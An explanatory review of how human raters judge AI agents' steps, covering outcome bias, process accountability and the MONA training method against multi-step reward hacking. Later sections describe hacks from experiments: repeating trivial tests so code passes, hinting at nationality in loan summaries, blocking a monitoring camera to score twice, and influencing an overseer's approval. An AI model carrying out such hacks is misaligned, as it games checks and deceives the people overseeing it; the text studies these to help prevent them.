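To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online for a game in which a van drives around a 10 × 10 grid. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. They also lost a point or two for each move on a road, and coins and roadblocks changed the score slightly. Participants learned the rules by playing, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

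They measured each model by its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the answers people actually gave.

| Preference model | Loss on people's choices |
|---|---|
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Chance (50% each way) | 0.69 |

Regret predicted the choices modestly better. A loss of 0.57 is equivalent to always giving the chosen answer a probability of about 57%, and a loss of 0.62 to about 54%. Both losses are high partly because people could answer "same", and a model's loss on those answers can't be below 0.69. Choices in the game were also clearly much noisier than the 98% in the grid example would suggest, since that example assumes that a point of reward has a fixed and fairly strong influence.

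A second test checked whether people considered the van's future prospects, beyond the points it collected in a segment. Among pairs whose segments differed by a fixed number of points, preferences still varied with how much each segment had improved or worsened the van's prospects, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

This supports the second premise as a description of how people rate, at least in an easy case. The participants knew exactly what everything was worth and could see the whole map. The designers had deliberately made the best route hard to find from most positions, but bad driving was easy to spot. The regret model assumes that raters can recognise optimal behaviour when they see it, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true when raters have less expertise. The study shows that people look ahead, but it provides little evidence of how well they would do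 so in a month-long research project.

Better instructions might stop raters from looking ahead. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in a similar game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Nine people answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", and nine others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second wording moved choices towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people were already close to judging that way.

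Explicit training had a stronger effect within the same game, but the effect didn't always carry over to a new one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught some people to calculate regret, then gave them a new game with different rewards. Their choices fitted the regret model no better than those of untrained people, and the team suspected mental fatigue. People who had learned to calculate partial return did shift towards it in the new game, but their choices still fitted partial return less closely than untrained people's choices fitted regret. So a developer who wants raters to ignore the future can probably reduce how much they forecast, but some forecasting is likely to remain.

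### What an algorithm learns from such ratings

A developer who assumes that people judge only what happened within a segment may get something quite different from a reward function. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) worked out that if people in fact choose by regret, the standard algorithm learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, meaning how much worse each action is than the best one available.

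Knox and colleagues proved that using the exact optimal advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. It also removes the need to plan, because the highest-scoring action in each situation is already the best one for the long run. In practice the learned scores contain errors, and a model that adds them up as rewards can learn to seek or avoid the end of a task for no good reason. Choosing the highest-scoring action each time avoids this problem, and Knox and colleagues recommend it as simpler and more appropriate.

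This matters for schemes that train each step only on its own score. In the two-step example from Jia and colleagues, such a scheme trained the policy to go the wrong way. If the rater assumes the best possible continuation instead of a weak one, going left has an advantage of 0 and going right has an advantage of −1/3, so the policy correctly goes left.

### Ratings that change as the learner improves

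People do not always compare a step with the best possible one. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green cells. Participants rated every move from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous praise). The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third round it was alright for every group, and the dog avoided the green cells but took a detour. The table shows how people rated the first move of the third round, which was the same for everyone.

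| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: walked straight through the green cells | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright: avoided them, with a detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles advantage over the learner's current policy. Suppose the three routes are worth 0, 0.6 and 1. The middle route is then 0.6 better than usual for the bad dog and 0.4 worse than usual for the good dog, which matches the signs in the table. The alright dog was already taking the middle route, so the model predicts a rating near zero, but people gave that dog the lowest mean rating. Although the difference between the alright and good groups was not statistically significant, comparison with the current policy can't be the whole explanation. Some participants may have been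 comparing the move with the best route, or losing patience.

If ratings depend on the learner, they go out of date as the learner changes. A rater may praise a rough draft of an experiment from a weak model and mark down the same draft from a strong one. A developer who pools the two sets of ratings, or keeps training on the old ones, treats different judgments as if they measured the same thing. MacGlashan and colleagues accounted for this by designing a learning algorithm that treats each rating as a comment on the current policy. One of the team used it to teach a small robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. An older method that treated ratings as fixed values tended to forget earlier lessons when it learned new ones.

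### Forecasts that rest on false beliefs

Under the third premise, a rating can be no better than the rater's forecasting. Ranking steps requires less accurate forecasting than this may suggest. A rater who thinks a project has an 80% chance of success when the true figure is 30% can still rank its next steps correctly, because the error affects them all. False beliefs do more damage to the ranking when they favour one step over another.

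*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot looking for treasure that lies to its right on a grid. A rater may prefer a step to the left if they wrongly believe that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. An algorithm that knows the true map and assumes that the rater does too will wrongly conclude that the rater likes the left side of the grid.

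Their remedy is to model each choice as depending on

*R* + *V*(end)

where *V* is now the rater's own estimate of the future, which may be wrong. The algorithm learns the reward function and this estimate as separate quantities. Marklund and Van Roy proved that, under certain consistency assumptions, the reward function it recovers matches the rater's real goals even when the estimate is mistaken. They tested this with two simulated raters on a 5 × 5 grid who shared a goal but disagreed about whether the grid wrapped around. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both, although it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to get the error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both segments in a pair ended in the same place, because the forecasts then cancel out.

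So the third premise has an exception, because an algorithm can still learn the rater's goals when the rater's forecasts are bad. But the AI then pursues those goals using its own knowledge of the world, which is training on outcomes again. When the rating itself is the reward, training doesn't separate the goal from the forecast, so the robot learns to walk left.

### If approval already contains the consequences

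Researchers call training *myopic* when each step learns only from its own score, as in the audit protocol that Byrnes reconstructed. AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety research, discussed another myopic method, MONA, which also relies on an overseer's view of whether an action is good. If that view is a forecast of long-run results, it is hard to see how this differs from training on the results themselves, and several safety researchers have debated the question.

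To train a useful AI, the rater has to approve of steps that lead to good results much later. An AI that plans far ahead will find more of those steps, so training on approval rewards long-range planning just as training on outcomes does. In fact the two are formally interchangeable if the AI can't interfere with the scoring. Let *M*(*s*, *a*) be the approval for action *a* in situation *s*. Then there is always a reward function for which *M* is the best achievable long-run total, namely

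reward = *M*(*s*, *a*) − (highest approval available in the next situation)

In the earlier grid example, suppose the rater's approval for a move is the reward for that move plus the best total still achievable after it. Moving towards the goal from four moves away gets −1 − 3 = −4, and the best next move gets −1 − 2 = −3. Subtracting the second approval from the first gives −1, the reward per move that the rater had in mind. An AI that maximises approval one step at a time will behave identically to one that maximises this reward over the whole task.

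The sceptics add that training on approval demands more of people than training on outcomes. Someone training a Go program on its results only has to recognise a win, but training it on approval requires them to know how good each move is, so they must play better than the program or have help from a stronger player. Similarly, someone rating a business email has to decide at once whether it was good, while training on outcomes can wait until the result is known.

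The main reply is that a forecast depends on what the rater believes will happen, not on what actually happens. In the lidar example, suppose the AI tries a hundred versions of its email to the supplier during training, and one happens to deceive suppliers especially well. The rater will approve of that version more only if they can see in advance that it will work better, and a rater who sees why it works has a chance to object to the lie.

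The formal equivalence doesn't undermine this reply, because the equivalent reward function is built from the rater's beliefs. For the rater who thinks the grid wraps around, that function rewards the robot for walking left, even though nothing valuable is there. The equivalence shows that approval can encourage long-range plans, but not that it encourages every plan that works.

The protection is only as large as the gap between what the rater foresees and what happens, and that gap also limits how useful the AI can become. Sceptics argue that a rater who can judge the early steps of building a rocket must foresee the later ones in great detail, down to which bolts the rocket will need. A rater who foresees that much will also foresee most of the effective tricks, and may approve some without recognising them as tricks. The protection also depends on the AI being unable to influence the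 rater's forecast.

The remaining disagreement is about errors. Defenders of myopic training expect a mistaken approval to do limited harm because it reinforces one particular step, whereas a mistaken reward trains the AI to pursue that reward by any available route. Sceptics answer that ratings of different steps are not independent. If the rater approves steps according to whether they will bring in more money, one mistaken belief about what makes money will bias hundreds of ratings in the same direction. Defenders respond that a person would still notice and reject a step that looked like a grab for power. That is true only if raters judge the step itself as well as its expected results, so this defence relies on the exceptions to the first premise.

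## How knowing the outcome changes human judgment of decisions

A rater who scores a step early doesn't know its result, but psychologists have mostly studied people who judge a decision after learning how it turned out. They have found that this knowledge distorts people's judgment. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision more highly because it turned out well, even when people learn nothing from the result about what the decision-maker could have known. The stronger this bias is, the more a developer gains by hiding results from raters.

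### One decision with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation. It would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. On average, the students rated this decision 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

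Each student rated both the successful and unsuccessful versions of a decision, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Even so, the successful version got the higher rating in 44% of matched pairs and the lower rating in 9%. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, and those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight thought they had ignored outcomes, but all four had given successes higher ratings on average.

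A physician may know things about a patient that a reader doesn't, so a death could be fair evidence of poor judgment. Baron and Hershey therefore also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could know more than the stated odds. People rated a man who chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, his average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200 instead, it was 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

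In another experiment, the better decision-maker got the worse result. Students read about a classmate who drew two cards, choosing between two decks each time, with a $20 prize for a red card. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. The classmate tried the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching makes sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck is short of red ones, but a win is a reason to stay. Among 29 students who read that the classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. Among 29 who read that the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

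Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. This gap was larger than in the original study, perhaps because participants had no earlier answer to copy. Most thought the outcome should count, so judging by it was consistent with their own standard. The 44 who thought it should not count also showed the bias, with averages of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

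### Physicians who review other physicians

Knowing the outcome changes experts' judgments too. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney took 21 cases in which a patient was injured under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, to judge the care. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

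Those studies could not separate the effect of good outcomes from that of bad ones, because every participant learned an outcome. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) added a group that learned no outcome. Their 191 participants were Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners, some still in training. The team chose cases in which the quality of care ranged from excellent to poor, and assigned the outcomes at random.

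| Case and quality of care | What physicians judged | No outcome given | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | Care was adequate | 84% | 88% | 44% |
| | Chance of a bad outcome | 15% | 20% | 32% |
| Trauma, below-average care | Care was adequate | 31% | 43% | 9% |
| | Chance of a bad outcome | 32% | 32% | 44% |
| Chest pain, poor care | Care was adequate | 8% | 24% | 5% |
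| | Chance of a bad outcome | 49% | 38% | 62% |

Physicians who didn't know the outcome rated the care in line with its intended quality. A bad outcome roughly halved approval of the good care, and a good outcome tripled approval of the poor care. In a fourth case, where a patient with a headache received excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference to the ratings.

The estimated chances in the table measure *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it was. In Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, people who knew how a story had ended overestimated the probability that people who didn't know would give to that ending. Outcome bias, by contrast, can change how people rate a decision even when they agree on the odds, as with the roulette wheel. The two biases can add up. A physician who learns that a patient got worse may think the danger was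 easier to see, and may also judge the decision more harshly for the same danger. Annotators who trace an AI agent's failure back to its first mistake risk both biases.

Asking raters to concentrate on process may not stop the outcome from affecting their scores. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors of trainee doctors assessed identical reasoning with different outcomes. In one case, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovered or turned out to have the clot. Across six such cases, the average score was 6.26 out of 10 after good outcomes and 5.25, below the Dutch pass mark of 6, after bad ones. Yet 97% of the supervisors' comments were about the trainee's process. Supervisors who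 scored the trainees again after writing these comments gave much the same marks.

Hiding the result removes useful evidence when the rater doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are legitimate evidence in this case, especially if decision-makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators about what they knew. An auditor who reads an AI's proposal without having seen the five hours of work behind it is in this position, and a bad result could be a clue that the AI had ignored or concealed something.

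Raters who can't see the result can still imagine one. Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. If raters think the same way, they may rate a step that raises the chance of success from 80% to 90% higher than one that raises it from 10% to 20%, although both add 10 percentage points.

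### Answering for the method or for the result

Employers similarly choose between *process accountability*, which requires staff to justify how they made a decision, and *outcome accountability*, which requires them to answer for how it turned out. Experiments on these two kinds of accountability study the person being judged, so they are more relevant to what a policy might learn from step ratings than to how accurate the ratings are.

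Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, reviewed laboratory studies that mostly favoured holding people accountable for how they decide rather than for the results. People who expected to explain their methods searched for information more thoroughly and were less inclined to keep investing in a failing project. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that they also gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. One proposed explanation is that demanding good results adds stress without showing people how to achieve them.

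The benefit of process accountability seems to depend on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) report three studies in which it improved judgments when each clue contributed separately to the answer, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. They argue that having to explain themselves helps people find explicit rules but does not improve judgments based on resemblance to remembered cases. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports no benefit at all.

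Patil and colleagues also doubted that the favourable results would hold in real organisations. Participants in the laboratory usually didn't know which methods their evaluators approved of, so their safest option was to consider a question from several sides. Employees often do know, and can follow the approved method even if it works badly. A model that trains for a long time on the same raters' scores is more like the employee, because it learns from the scores what those raters approve of.

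The largest test took place in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from August 2014 to June 2015. The test's 1,850 participants gave probabilities for up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The organisers trained the main groups in forecasting and then randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, on process, or equally on both. Half of the process score was based on habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as making more forecasts per question. For the other half, fellow forecasters rated people's written reasoning without seeing the probability it supported.

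| What forecasters answered for | Error of the group's average forecast | How often their explanations changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

Error is measured by the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the forecast and what happened and runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2. The group held accountable for process did worst, and it fell further behind over the season. Typical individuals differed less between groups than the group averages did. But process accountability helped people share what they knew. Their explanations led more readers to change their forecasts, and those readers improved just as much as readers of the other groups' explanations.

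In all three groups, the more often people reported using the recommended techniques, the better their forecasts were. Yet the people who earned points for using the techniques were less accurate than those who earned points for accuracy. Perhaps the techniques went with better forecasts partly because careful forecasters tended to use them, and rewarding their use did not make people more careful. The organisers acknowledged that a better way of scoring people's use of the techniques might have changed the result. The people rewarded for using the techniques also learned how the questions turned out, so the experiment does not show what happens when people never see results.

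*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, a 2017 dissertation, reports that accountability generally failed to improve judgments on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made them worse.

### Reviewing research before the data exist

Scientific journals already judge some work without its results. For a *registered report*, researchers submit their question and methods before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan properly. The auditors in the protocol that Byrnes reconstructed would judge an AI's proposals in much the same way.

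Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Ordinary journals' preference for positive findings probably explains much of this gap, though researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses. Also in 2021, Soderberg, Errington and colleagues had 353 researchers evaluate 29 registered reports and 57 similar papers. The evaluators rated the registered reports' methods as clearly more rigorous and the reports themselves as about equally novel and creative. Careful researchers may be more likely to choose the format, so review without results may not explain all of the difference in rigor.

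Reviewers of a registered report mainly judge whether the study would be informative whatever its result, which is closer to judging validity than progress. The two comparisons therefore support the idea that experts can recognise a sound test in advance, but neither measures whether experts can predict which of several sound tests will lead to a discovery. A rater choosing an AI's next experiment needs some of this predictive ability.

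### When experience makes a rater reliable

Daniel Kahneman documented errors in human judgment, while Gary Klein studied professionals, such as fire commanders, whose quick judgments often worked. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They warned that an expert's confidence does not reliably show whether these conditions hold.

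Tasks that take an AI agent several days only partly meet the first condition. Some cues are dependable, such as a failing software test, but others may change with each new model. A rater who has learned that one model hedges when it is guessing may misread a later model that hedges out of habit.

Feedback is the larger problem, because a rater can find out in minutes whether a program runs but may wait days to learn whether its design was a good choice. By then the agent has taken hundreds of other steps, any of which could explain the result. Following many runs at once gives the rater more results but doesn't make it clearer which step caused each one. If the developer never reveals the results, raters can gain years of practice and grow more confident without becoming more accurate.

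Hiding outcomes protects the rating of a step from outcome bias, but raters who never see outcomes can't learn from them. Baron and Hershey's distinction between one decision and a series of similar ones suggests a way to prevent the bias and still let raters learn. A long series of draws shows roughly what share of a deck's cards are red, and so whether someone was right to choose that deck, which a single red card can't show. A developer could collect each rating first and only later show the rater how a large number of comparable steps turned out, using real or simulated results.

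Raters would still need help to draw the right lessons. In *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions*, Redelmeier and Shafir (2024) presented medical scenarios to 1,497 patients and 100 clinicians. Participants were more likely to favour continuing a dubious treatment if symptoms had improved slightly after it began, even though the improvement could have been a coincidence. Prompt and consistent feedback can mislead people too. Kahneman and Klein tell of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

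## How far a step rating may depend on outcomes

Outcomes can mislead a rater, and during training they also give the AI a target to optimize for. The audit protocol that Byrnes reconstructed scores each proposal before anyone acts on it, so the actual outcome cannot affect the score. The harder cases are ratings that depend on outcomes indirectly, through a simulation, a prediction market or another model that finishes the task.

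MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method that depends on how far developers let outcomes influence step ratings. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed it to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an AI needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. MONA is meant to remove the incentive for such hacks even when the *overseer*, the person or system that rates the steps, can't recognise the bad behaviour.

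### Two training objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + E[*V*(*s*′)]

where *r* is the reward for the action itself, *s*′ is the next situation, *V*(*s*′) is the value from there onward, and E is an average over what might happen. MONA drops the second term and puts a judgment in its place:

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

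The *immediate reward* *r*ᴵ covers what the action achieves at once, which is nothing for most intermediate steps. The *approval* *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Both ordinary training and MONA can favour an action whose benefit comes fifty steps later. In ordinary training, the later reward reinforces the action, while MONA reinforces it only if the overseer expected it to help.

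In one of the team's test environments, a model writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code, which earns reward for passing those tests. The rating of the tests covers whether they are correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. With invented numbers, the two objectives compare like this:

| First step | Rating of the tests | Expected reward for the code | Ordinary objective | MONA objective |
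|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| One trivial test, repeated ten times | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training rewards trivial tests because they make the second step easy, whereas MONA rewards varied ones. The rater in MONA doesn't need to know why a model might write the same test ten times.

But if the rater gave both sets 0.9, MONA would not steer the model towards either, and the result would depend on what the model already tended to write. Filan raised this problem with Lindner, who helped develop the method, in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an episode of the AXRP podcast. Lindner thought that the AI grader in the experiment had probably favoured more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He also expected the early steps of a reward hack to look odd enough for human raters to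 mark them down a little, even if they couldn't say what was wrong, and a small difference would be enough. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the ratings are tied.

Unlike most process supervision, MONA therefore neither passes rewards back to earlier steps nor lets ratings depend on observed consequences. The second restriction excludes step labels that come from rollouts, such as the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues.

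### Which situations the agent gains from controlling

Farquhar and colleagues state the safety argument as a theorem about *control incentives*, a concept that Everitt, Carey and colleagues set out in *Agent Incentives* (2021). The definition uses a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive over something if a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the agent's objective.

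Let *a*ᵢ be the action at step *i*, *s*ᵢ the situation it produces, and *r*ⱼ the reward at any later step *j*. Ordinary training contains the path

*a*ᵢ → *s*ᵢ → *s*ᵢ₊₁ → … → *s*ⱼ → *r*ⱼ

Every later reward counts, so every situation on the way is worth controlling. Under MONA, only two paths from the action end in a reward that counts:

*a*ᵢ → *s*ᵢ → *r*ᵢᴵ

*a*ᵢ → *s*ᵢ → *r*ᵢᴬ

When an agent under ordinary training chooses action *a*ᵢ, it has control incentives over the states *s*ᵢ, …, *s*ₙ and the rewards *r*ᵢ, …, *r*ₙ, where *n* is the last step. A MONA agent has them only over the current state *s*ᵢ and the current rewards *r*ᵢᴵ and *r*ᵢᴬ, so it gains nothing at step *i* from making a later reward easier to get.

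The proof is only a few lines long once the diagram is drawn, so the argument depends mostly on the diagram being correct. *Agent Incentives* gives an example where omitting one arrow hides a real incentive. MONA's diagram has no arrow into the approval from anything that happens after *s*ᵢ. If the overseer waits to see the result, or bases the approval on a simulation of it, the diagram needs new arrows, and the incentive to control the later situations returns.

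Even if training matches the diagram, the agent has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a rater believe that a step will turn out well. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, so a model that already has goals of its own could still carry out a multi-step hack that its training never encouraged.

### How good a short-sighted agent can be

Training one step at a time can still produce good plans. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval equals the expected later reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds an equally good policy. If the approval equals the expected later reward under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert.

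In the two-step example from Jia and colleagues, ratings based on a weak continuation misled a step-by-step learner. A MONA agent given those ratings would still get a total of 2/3, which is more than the 0 that the policy behind the ratings gets, but less than the best possible total of 1.

Both proofs measure success by the reward the developers wrote down. If that reward has a loophole, the policy that scores highest may be a reward hack, and approval that predicted the reward perfectly would then teach the AI that hack. MONA's safety depends on the overseer valuing plans they understand and approve of, so better forecasts of a flawed reward can make MONA less safe.

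### Six ways to produce the approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of producing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Their loan task helps show how these differ. An AI summarises a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant after reading only its own summary. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow indicates the "correct" decision 70% of the time, while nationality indicates it every time. The reward hack is to hint at nationality in the summary and then base the decision on that hint.

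1. The overseer forecasts how they would finish the task themselves. A hint earns approval only if the overseer can see themselves making use of it. This leaves little room for multi-step hacks, but it also gives no credit for a good step that the overseer wouldn't know how to follow up.
2. The overseer forecasts how useful the step will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. A hint can now earn approval if the overseer expects it to bring a high score and doesn't realise why. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than making and executing one. Their main experiments used ratings of this kind.
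3. The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team. A hint can earn approval if the predictor spots it, even if the overseer never does.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in an accurate simulator or in reality, and bases the approval on the reward they get. A hint earns approval whenever it sways the overseer's own decision, whether or not they notice. Hacks that the overseer would almost never complete, even by accident, still earn nothing.
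5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator. Hints that no person would respond to can now earn approval, and so can nearly everything else that ordinary training would reward. Only hacks that depend on something missing from the simulator drop out.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer calculates the approval from the final reward. MONA is then the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, and every hack is possible again.

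The order is only rough, because a prediction market good enough to forecast the agent's decision would give much the same ratings as a simulator in which the agent makes that decision.

### Asking a stronger predictor

A prediction market seems to respect the rule against using outcomes, because it gives its forecast before anything has happened. The loan task shows why that isn't enough. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most

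0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

An agent that uses nationality can earn an average reward of 1. Suppose the overseer opens a market to predict the reward each summary will lead to. Neutral summaries trade at around 0.4. Then one trader notices that some summaries hint at nationality, and buys until their price is close to 1. The overseer sees a summary that looks promising because of its high price, and approves it. Training reinforces a hack that the overseer didn't understand and that the trader had no reason to report.

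Farquhar and colleagues call this a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone who knows more than you to act in your interest. Earlier in the paper, though, they include prediction markets and whole research projects among the good ways to construct approval, as long as nobody uses the actual outcome of the agent's action. That condition is too weak if the predictor can detect a hack that the overseer can't.

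Filan suggested that the danger depends on how much the overseer knows. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward won't give the hack extra approval, and one who foresees both the reward and how the agent will get it can object. The danger arises when the overseer foresees the reward but not how the agent will get it. A market price puts the overseer in this position because it is a number without reasons.

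Lindner agreed that a market could fail like this, but thought a person who imagines the future step by step was unlikely to, because they would have to be very good at predicting where a plan leads and still miss what is wrong with it. On this view, a market would also be fairly safe if all its traders reasoned like the overseer. A research team has an advantage over a market because the overseer can ask for its reasons and refuse to approve a step whose success nobody can explain. This works only if the team has noticed the hack and is willing to mention it, so a developer who rewards predictors only for accuracy loses some of this advantage.

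Filan gave an example of the same gap without a market, in which an AI hands part of its job to another optimiser, such as a company or a computer program, and tells it to pursue some target. The overseer can predict that the optimiser will hit the target, because that is its purpose, without having any idea how. Lindner said that approving such a step in effect includes the outcome reward in the rating ahead of time. An overseer could refuse to approve new optimisers, but Filan doubted that people could reliably recognise one, because so many ordinary things count, including asking a friend to help.

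A predictor also has to forecast what the overseer will think later, which may not be what the overseer would endorse now. Filan imagined an AI that makes slightly intoxicating chemicals. A rater who foresees feeling good and giving a thumbs-up might give the thumbs-up in advance. Lindner replied that a person who watches a simulation of themselves taking the chemical and then approving of it would be more suspicious than one who has already taken it. This is an advantage of forecasts over outcomes, but it depends on the rater looking at the whole course of events and not just the final score.

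### Ratings from a frozen model

Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA in three environments, using the same ratings for both. Ordinary training produced multi-step reward hacking in all three, and MONA did not.

The team designed these environments to bring out such hacks. In another environment, which they left out of the main results, two agents bid against each other and could earn more by taking turns winning with low bids. The agents tried several ways of colluding, but ordinary training never converged on any of them, so there was no learned collusion for MONA to prevent.

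The most direct test of outcome dependence used the loan task. In the standard version, an AI grader rated the summary by checking it for references to nationality. In the new version, a *frozen* model (one that training does not change) read the summary and decided whether to grant the loan. The reward for that decision was then used as the approval for the summary, and the agent still learned from one step at a time.

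Multi-step reward hacking returned. The agent quickly learned to hint at nationality in ways that influenced the frozen model's decisions. To confirm this, the team changed only the nationality on each application. The change affected the loan decisions of the agent whose approval came from rollouts, but had little effect on those of the agent whose approval came from the AI grader.

MONA removes the agent's incentive to cooperate with its own later self, but it doesn't address other models that respond to what the agent writes. A frozen model is a fixed part of the agent's surroundings, so the agent can learn by trial and error what influences it, even when, as here, nobody has trained that model to look for hints.

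Whether this was a multi-step hack is debatable. Farquhar and colleagues found that the hack produced by ordinary training changed over time. Early on, the agent wrote summaries that would sway a frozen model about as well as they swayed the agent itself. Later it learned hints that worked better on itself than on the frozen model, so the two steps had begun to depend on each other. They describe the early version as closer to a single-step hack. By that standard, the hack that came back with the rollouts looks like a single-step manipulation of whatever supplies the approval, which MONA was never able to prevent. The conclusion for developers is much the same, because ratings from rollouts gave the agent something to manipulate that ratings from the AI grader did not.

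The loan task is weaker evidence of how well forecasts can guide an agent. In one run the team accidentally reversed the sign of the grader's penalty, so the grader rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results hardly changed. The model almost never mentioned nationality, perhaps because of its earlier safety training. The rating of the summary therefore taught the MONA agent very little, yet its summaries were good enough for a fair decision. Lindner attributed this to the short applications, which had perhaps five to ten relevant facts, and to the agent being free to repeat them all. Longer applications and a word limit on the summaries would have made the test harder. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, already small by 2025 standards, and each task had only two steps.

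### Noisy forecasts in a gridworld

The team used Camera Dropbox, a toy world on a 4 × 4 grid, to study longer tasks and worse forecasts. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the run ends when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01, so an agent that blocks the camera first can push in a second box and score again.

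The team trained a policy to behave as intended and set the approval equal to the further score this policy could be expected to earn from the agent's new position. Because the policy would never push in a second box, blocking the camera didn't raise that expected score. The team then added random noise to the approval to simulate an overseer who forecasts badly.

They also varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of steps over which training takes real rewards into account before it relies on approval. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon of 50, the length of a full run, is ordinary reinforcement learning. The results followed a pattern:

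- With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended at a horizon of 1 and learned to block the camera at long horizons.
- With noisy approval, the agent often failed at a horizon of 1. A somewhat longer horizon made it competent again, because real rewards made up for the bad forecasts.
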